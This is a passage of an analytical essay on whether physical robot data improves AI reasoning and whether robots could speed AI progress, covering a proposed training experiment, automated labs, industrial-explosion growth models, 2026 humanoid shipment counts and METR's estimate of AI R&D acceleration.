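A model can also describe a scene correctly and still fail to act in it. *VABench* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) measured this gap. The best general-purpose model it tested located the target every time and judged spatial relations correctly 78.9% of the time, but completed only 53.93% of the simulated tasks. In one matched comparison, letting the model choose its own camera views raised success from 27.86% to 57.50%. Choosing views helped the model get the information it needed for the task, but the experiment didn't test whether doing so made it better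 at anything afterwards.

Before scientists can calculate anything, they also have to propose a theory, choose a question worth asking and turn it into a definite problem. According to Chandra and colleagues, AI agents have yet to make a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics on their own. Physical experience might help with those early steps, but no experiment has shown that it does, and human physicists develop theories about black holes without any physical experience of them.

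The record also can't show whether physical training would have produced the same abilities sooner. Testing this requires comparing two models that differ only in their training data.

### An experiment nobody has reported

A suitable experiment would start with five copies of one partly trained model and give each the same amount of further computation. The copies would share 90% of their new data, consisting of text, code and pictures, and only the remaining 10% would differ.

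| Copy | Remaining 10% of the data |
|---|---|
| A | more text, code and pictures |
| B | video of robots acting |
| C | the same video with questions and answers |
| D | the same video with the robots' commands |
| E | the same video with commands taken from other moments |

Copy E would see the same kinds of numbers as copy D, but E's numbers wouldn't match what happened in the video. If D did better than E, the link between an action and its result must have been useful. The robots should choose many of their actions at random, for the same reason as in the warehouse example. Much of the data could come from simulated robots, and a smaller experiment could test whether real robots add anything.

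The researchers would publish the list of tests before training began, so that they couldn't pick out the few where scores happened to improve. The list should include mathematics, programming, long-term planning and questions about causes in fields such as medicine, all without pictures. It should also include some robot tasks, to confirm that copy D had learned from the actions. Each copy would need several training runs, since two runs on the same data can give slightly different results.

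The tests would have to be large. For a model that gets a share *p* of its answers right, the number of questions needed to detect a gain of δ is roughly

*n* = 2*p*(1 − *p*) · (2.8/δ)²

where 2.8 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gain at the usual 5% significance level. With *p* = 0.8 and δ = 0.01, *n* is about 25,000. Comparing the copies question by question would reduce this number, but a few hundred questions would miss a small benefit.

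If copy D did best on mathematics, programming and causal questions, that would be the first good evidence that acting improves thought in general. If D improved only on questions about objects and space, robot data would be useful for teaching a model about one subject, as chemistry textbooks are.

If B did as well as D, the commands would have added nothing, and people with cameras could provide the same benefit without robots. If C did best, most of the improvement would be due to the people or models that wrote the answers.

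If A matched or beat all the others, physical data would have no advantage at that scale. Supporters could reasonably ask for a repeat with more action data, a larger model, or one that learned continually from its own actions. If D did worse than A, either the extra robot data would have displaced something more useful, or the model would have forgotten part of what it knew. Testing D on its original abilities during training could help show which had happened.

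A comparison at equal computation also favors robots, because it leaves out how much more it costs to record physical actions than to copy text from the web.

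## Could robots speed up the growth of AI capability?

Robots could speed up AI progress even if handling objects teaches a model nothing about mathematics or programming. AI companies need chips, electricity and buildings, and people still do much of the physical work of supplying them. Robots that did this work faster or more cheaply would give researchers more computing power.

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes three ways AI could speed up its own development: by improving its software, by designing better chips and by producing more chips. Better software can run on existing computers straight away, but producing more chips requires new factories, which take much longer. Robots could help mainly with chip production and the laboratory work behind better chips. They could also build more robots, but this would speed up AI development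 only if some of those robots then worked on chips or power.

| What the robots do | What AI gains | Slowest step |
|---|---|---|
| Run laboratory experiments | better materials for chips and batteries | waiting for reactions and tests, then adapting factories |
| Build chip factories, power plants and data centres | more computing power | specialised equipment and electricity supply |
| Build robots | more labour for the other two jobs | precision gears, then new factories |

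### Automated laboratories

In 2020, Benjamin Burger, Andrew Cooper and colleagues at the University of Liverpool reported that a wheeled robot with one arm had run 688 chemistry experiments in eight days. It carried samples between instruments while an algorithm used earlier results to choose the next mixtures. The aim was to produce hydrogen from water using light, and the best mixture was six times as active as the initial ones.

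Interpreting the results can be harder than handling the samples. In 2023, the A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, where robots mix and heat powders, reported making 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and colleagues re-examined the X-ray data and argued that the laboratory had discovered no new materials. They thought its software had misidentified disordered versions of known compounds as new ones.

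General-purpose models can now design laboratory experiments. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had cut the cost of producing a protein by 40%, after an automated laboratory tested more than 36,000 mixtures that the model had designed. The laboratory used specialised machines, which suit work that repeats the same few steps. A more general robot would help with awkward jobs such as lining a funnel with filter paper, which GR00T 2 has learned to do.

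Faster handling saves little time if the chemistry is slow. Suppose an experiment takes two hours of handling and eight hours in a furnace. A robot that handles samples *s* times as fast as a person finishes in

8 + 2/*s* hours.

With *s* = 10, that is 8.2 hours instead of 10. More furnaces would allow more experiments at once, but for an algorithm that learns from each round, the next results would still take eight hours. Getting a promising chip material to work in a factory can then take years. Most experiments in AI research itself run on computers, so there is nothing for a robot to handle.

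### Chips, power and buildings

Chip factories already use few people to move silicon wafers, because overhead vehicles carry them from machine to machine. A wafer typically spends about three months going through hundreds of steps. Robots could help more with building the factories, which usually takes two to four years. But a leading chip factory also needs lithography machines, which print the circuit patterns, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced ones.

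Power plants and data centres need more manual work on site, including a lot of wiring. Robots that could do this work would ease the shortage of electricians, but they would not shorten the wait for a grid connection, or for transformers and gas turbines that suppliers have already promised to other customers.

Differences between countries also suggest that labour is only part of the problem. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) reports that Tesla's car factory in Shanghai went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months, while similar projects outside China typically take two years or more. Permits, nearby suppliers and experience with large projects probably explain much of the gap, and robots on the building site wouldn't change any of these.

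### The industrial explosion

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research organisation, argued in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) that robots could eventually make physical production grow as software does, by using its output to produce more. They expect three stages. AI first directs human workers, which they think could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots then replace the workers, and robot factories produce copies of themselves in about a year. Much later, microscopic machines might copy themselves in days or weeks. Davidson and MacAskill discuss in *When will AI transform the physical world?* why self-improvement may be more plausible in physical industry than in software.

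Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates the speed of the second stage from US government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. The calculation is easiest to follow for a single product. Suppose that producing $1 worth of machines a year uses up 45 cents' worth of materials and worn-out equipment, and requires equipment and buildings worth 80 cents. If robots do all the work and the owner reinvests everything, 55 cents a year is left for new equipment. Capacity then grows at a rate of

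(1 − 0.45) / 0.80 ≈ 0.69 a year,

which doubles it in about a year with continuous compounding. Those figures are invented, but Binder gets a similar answer for all 402 industries together. Construction delays lengthen the doubling time, though it stays well below two years. Even if robots and their chips cost ten times as much, the result hardly changes, because they make up a small share of total output.

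Today's economy grows far more slowly because new factories would have no workers to staff them. Americans therefore consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. Even with capable AI, the change would start slowly. In Binder's model, electricity generation doubles in about four years and again in another two, while robot production rises from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years.

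Many economists doubt that growth could be this fast. Charles Jones, for example, compares production to a chain with weak links, where the tasks that machines can't do hold back everything else. Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, so output could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. This assumes that almost anyone can do the remaining task. If it is high-voltage electrical work and only one worker in ten can learn it, output could at most double.

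The tables also average over whole industries. An industry may have enough capacity on average and still be unable to deliver because one supplier can't make enough of one part. Binder's figure is therefore better evidence that automated growth could eventually be fast than that it would be fast in its first few years.

The more important limitation for AI progress is that Binder assumes AI can already do the cognitive work people do at a competitive cost. An industrial explosion that begins at that point could provide far more computing power for later systems, but it can't help create the first system with those abilities.

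### A robot that pays for more robots

A smaller version of the argument needs no advanced AI, only robots that earn more than they cost. Suppose a robot costs $40,000 and does $30,000 worth of work a year. Repairs, electricity and supervision cost $10,000, leaving $20,000 for more robots. Every two robots then pay for a third each year, so the fleet grows by 50% a year and doubles in

ln 2 / ln 1.5 ≈ 1.7 years.

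Fairly ordinary problems make this much slower.

| Assumption | Left to reinvest | Price of a robot | Yearly growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original case | $20,000 | $40,000 | 50% | 1.7 years |
| Robots stand idle 30% of the time | $11,000 | $40,000 | 27.5% | 2.9 years |
| Scarce parts raise the price | $20,000 | $60,000 | 33% | 2.4 years |
| A tenth of the fleet wears out each year | $20,000 | $40,000 | 40% | 2.1 years |
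| All three problems | $11,000 | $60,000 | 8% | 8.7 years |

Downtime is especially costly because the $10,000 in expenses remains. Losing 30% of the work removes 45% of the money for new robots.

Returns may also fall as the fleet grows, since owners will give the first robots the most valuable jobs. If the amount left to reinvest drops by a fifth with every doubling, the first four doublings take 1.7, 2.1, 2.5 and 3.0 years. Manufacturing experience has the opposite effect, because the cost of many products falls by a roughly constant percentage each time total production doubles, a pattern called *Wright's law*. If robots became a fifth cheaper with each doubling of the fleet, this would exactly cancel the falling returns. Forethought's expectation that growth will speed up depends on costs falling faster than that.

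Sometimes no amount of money will buy the parts. Denain and Rivière, who wrote their study for Epoch AI, find that the scarcest parts are *reducers*, gear units that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. Their reference humanoid needs six planetary reducers and four of a type called cycloidal. The world makes about three million of the first and two million of the second each year, enough for

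3,000,000 / 6 = 2,000,000 / 4 = 500,000 humanoids,

if no other industry gets any. Complicated hands could triple the number of reducers a robot needs.

In the original case, a fleet of one million robots would earn enough to buy 500,000 more a year, which is also the most that the supply of gear reducers would allow. Owners of a larger fleet could afford more robots than that, but there wouldn't be enough reducers to build them. With reducer output fixed, growing from two million robots to four million would take four years. Denain and Rivière expect reducer output to at least quadruple by 2030, which would raise the fleet size at which reducers become the limit to about four million.

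Robots would not remove this limit just by assembling other robots. Denain and Rivière estimate that it would take about 40,000 people to build factories producing ten million humanoids a year and 40,000 to 120,000 to run those factories, which are small numbers for a country the size of China. Robots would contribute more by making reducers or the machine tools that cut the gears.

Denain and Rivière think that if demand for capable robots surges at the end of 2027, humanoid production could clearly reach 1.5–3 million a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5–10 million. They leave out the possibility of robots building robots and assume people still run the factories.

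### Humanoids at work in 2026

Nobody knows exactly how many humanoids companies shipped in the first half of 2026. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) gives three different counts, and *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (Koetsier, 2026) reports a fourth, from the research firm IDC.

| Source of the count | Humanoids shipped, January–June 2026 |
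|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | 19,100 |
| Counterpoint Research | over 22,000 |
| IDC | nearly 25,000 |
| A Chinese industry alliance, Chinese makers only | over 30,000 |

Humanoid shipments kept growing after June. Counterpoint counted more than 16,000 in the third quarter and over 38,000 in the first nine months, according to DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026). In August, Counterpoint had forecast more than 50,000 for the year, or 210% growth, according to 钛媒体's *机构：2026年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近300%* (2026). At that rate, shipments would double about every seven months.

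Most of these robots don't do the kind of work that could speed up AI. Counterpoint estimates that over 60% of humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment, education, research and data collection, and another 19% guided visitors or shoppers (杨, 2026, *Counterpoint：2026 年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近 300%，商用落地持续提速*). Manufacturing took 13% and warehouses 5%, or about 4,000 robots together. Denain and Rivière estimate that companies made about 570,000 conventional robot arms in 2025, so they still do far more of the world's factory work than humanoids do.

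Some individual results are good. Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) reports that a G2 robot from PIABOT Robotics completed 2,283 tasks in eight hours without an error at an electronics manufacturer. If errors were independent and equally likely on every task, this would imply, with 95% confidence, an error rate below about one in 760. On another line, a G2 cut the time to tap holes in a seat-belt part from 18 seconds to as little as 12.9. The company supplied these figures, and both jobs were narrow.

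Soft materials are harder for robots to handle. Aitu, a Chinese sewing technology company, says its robots separate pieces of one type of fabric successfully 97% of the time. But its chief executive put their efficiency at only 20–30% of a person's, according to 潮新闻's *人形机器人进厂，效率只有人工3成？* (2026), and at a trade fair in May a prototype took ten seconds to move one piece of cloth to the table.

A robot's speed makes a large difference to how soon it pays for itself. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot that replaces a $30-an-hour worker around the clock would do so in 1,000 hours, or six weeks. At a quarter of a person's speed it would need 4,000 hours, which is two years of eight-hour shifts. Aitu's own estimate of the payback time is about 18 months. That could still be a good investment for a clothing factory with too few workers, but the savings would go to the factory, which might not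 spend them on more robots.

Warehouse robots have also worked at a modest pace. Agility Robotics announced in November 2025 that its Digit humanoids had moved more than 100,000 containers at a warehouse in Georgia, where they began commercial work in mid-2024. They averaged only a few hundred per working day.

Companies seldom publish *intervention rates* (how often a person has to step in), though these largely determine how much labour a robot saves. One attendant can look after at most ten robots if each needs three minutes of help every half-hour, but only two if each needs that help every six minutes. Figure's published goal for its robots at a BMW plant was zero interventions per shift, which doesn't show how many there actually were. 潮新闻's reporter found that humanoids training at a Zeekr car factory had gone back to the laboratory for adjustment, and that other manufacturers often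 gave the same reason for refusing visits.

### Software research needs no robots

AI is already speeding up AI research much more than robots are. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated Anthropic for eleven weeks and found that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's index of benchmark scores, the rate was 1.9 times the earlier one (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

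This estimate doesn't depend on robotics. METR examined benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and how employees used AI, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Although METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the analysis of bottlenecks was also redacted. Outsiders therefore can't check how METR treated shortages of chips or electricity.

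In a simple model of this research, used by Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, the rate of software progress is proportional to

*L*^0.55 · *C*^0.45,

where *L* is research labour, human or AI, and *C* is the computing power available for experiments. Labour alone would have to grow about 3.5-fold to double the rate. If computing power doubles as well, labour only has to double. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic had good reason to expand computing power as AI made its researchers more productive, and that allowing for this reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half.

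The same formula gives a rough idea of what robots could contribute. If their construction work gave a company 10% more computing power for experiments, software progress would be 1.1^0.45 ≈ 1.04 times as fast. Twice as much computing power would make it 1.37 times as fast. More chips would also help because developers need them to train the final models. In Cotra (2026), *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, overall capability depends on software improvements multiplied by training computation, and physical labour isn't a separate input.

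Robots would matter more if software progress could not continue without larger training runs. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes how this could happen if some improvements work only at larger scale, but calls the evidence shaky.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects software alone to be enough for rapid growth in AI capability. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all predict that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. They extrapolate trends in measures such as how well AI systems judge which research to pursue, how productive researchers are when using AI, and what share of research tasks AI does. None of their methods requires progress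 in robotics.

If these forecasts are right, robots will arrive too late to help much with automating AI research. Denain and Rivière's lower estimate of 1.5–3 million humanoids a year is for the end of 2030, and it assumes a surge in demand that hasn't happened yet. If progress slows because companies run out of chips or electricity, robots will have more time to make a difference. To do so, they would need to be good at making chip equipment or connecting power supplies, which are very different jobs from entertaining visitors or sorting parcels.

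### AI as a tool for robotics research

General-purpose models also speed up robotics by doing some of the engineering. In 2023, Yecheng Jason Ma and colleagues described Eureka, a system in which GPT-4 writes the reward formulas for reinforcement learning. GPT-4 reads the simulator's code and a description of the task, then proposes several formulas. Software trains a simulated robot with each formula and returns the results, and GPT-4 revises the best formula. After several rounds, its formulas beat those of human experts on 83% of 29 simulated tasks.

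DrEureka, a 2024 follow-up, also used the language model to set the ranges for domain randomisation. A physical robot dog trained this way could balance and walk on a yoga ball. Other researchers have used language models to write new simulated tasks and scenes, which make the training of policies more varied.

The models can also help with ordinary programming. In Anthropic's Project Fetch, the team with access to Claude completed seven of eight robot-dog tasks, while the team without it completed six. On the tasks both finished, the team with Claude took about half as long. There was only one small team on each side, so some of the difference could easily have come from the people involved.

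As programming gets faster, physical trials take up a larger share of a robotics project's time. If half of the time goes into writing code and half into trials, a model that writes the code ten times as fast makes the whole project about 1.8 times as fast. Better simulators could replace some of the trials. Cheaper robots would let a laboratory run more trials in parallel, especially if the robots could reset the scenes and repair common faults themselves.
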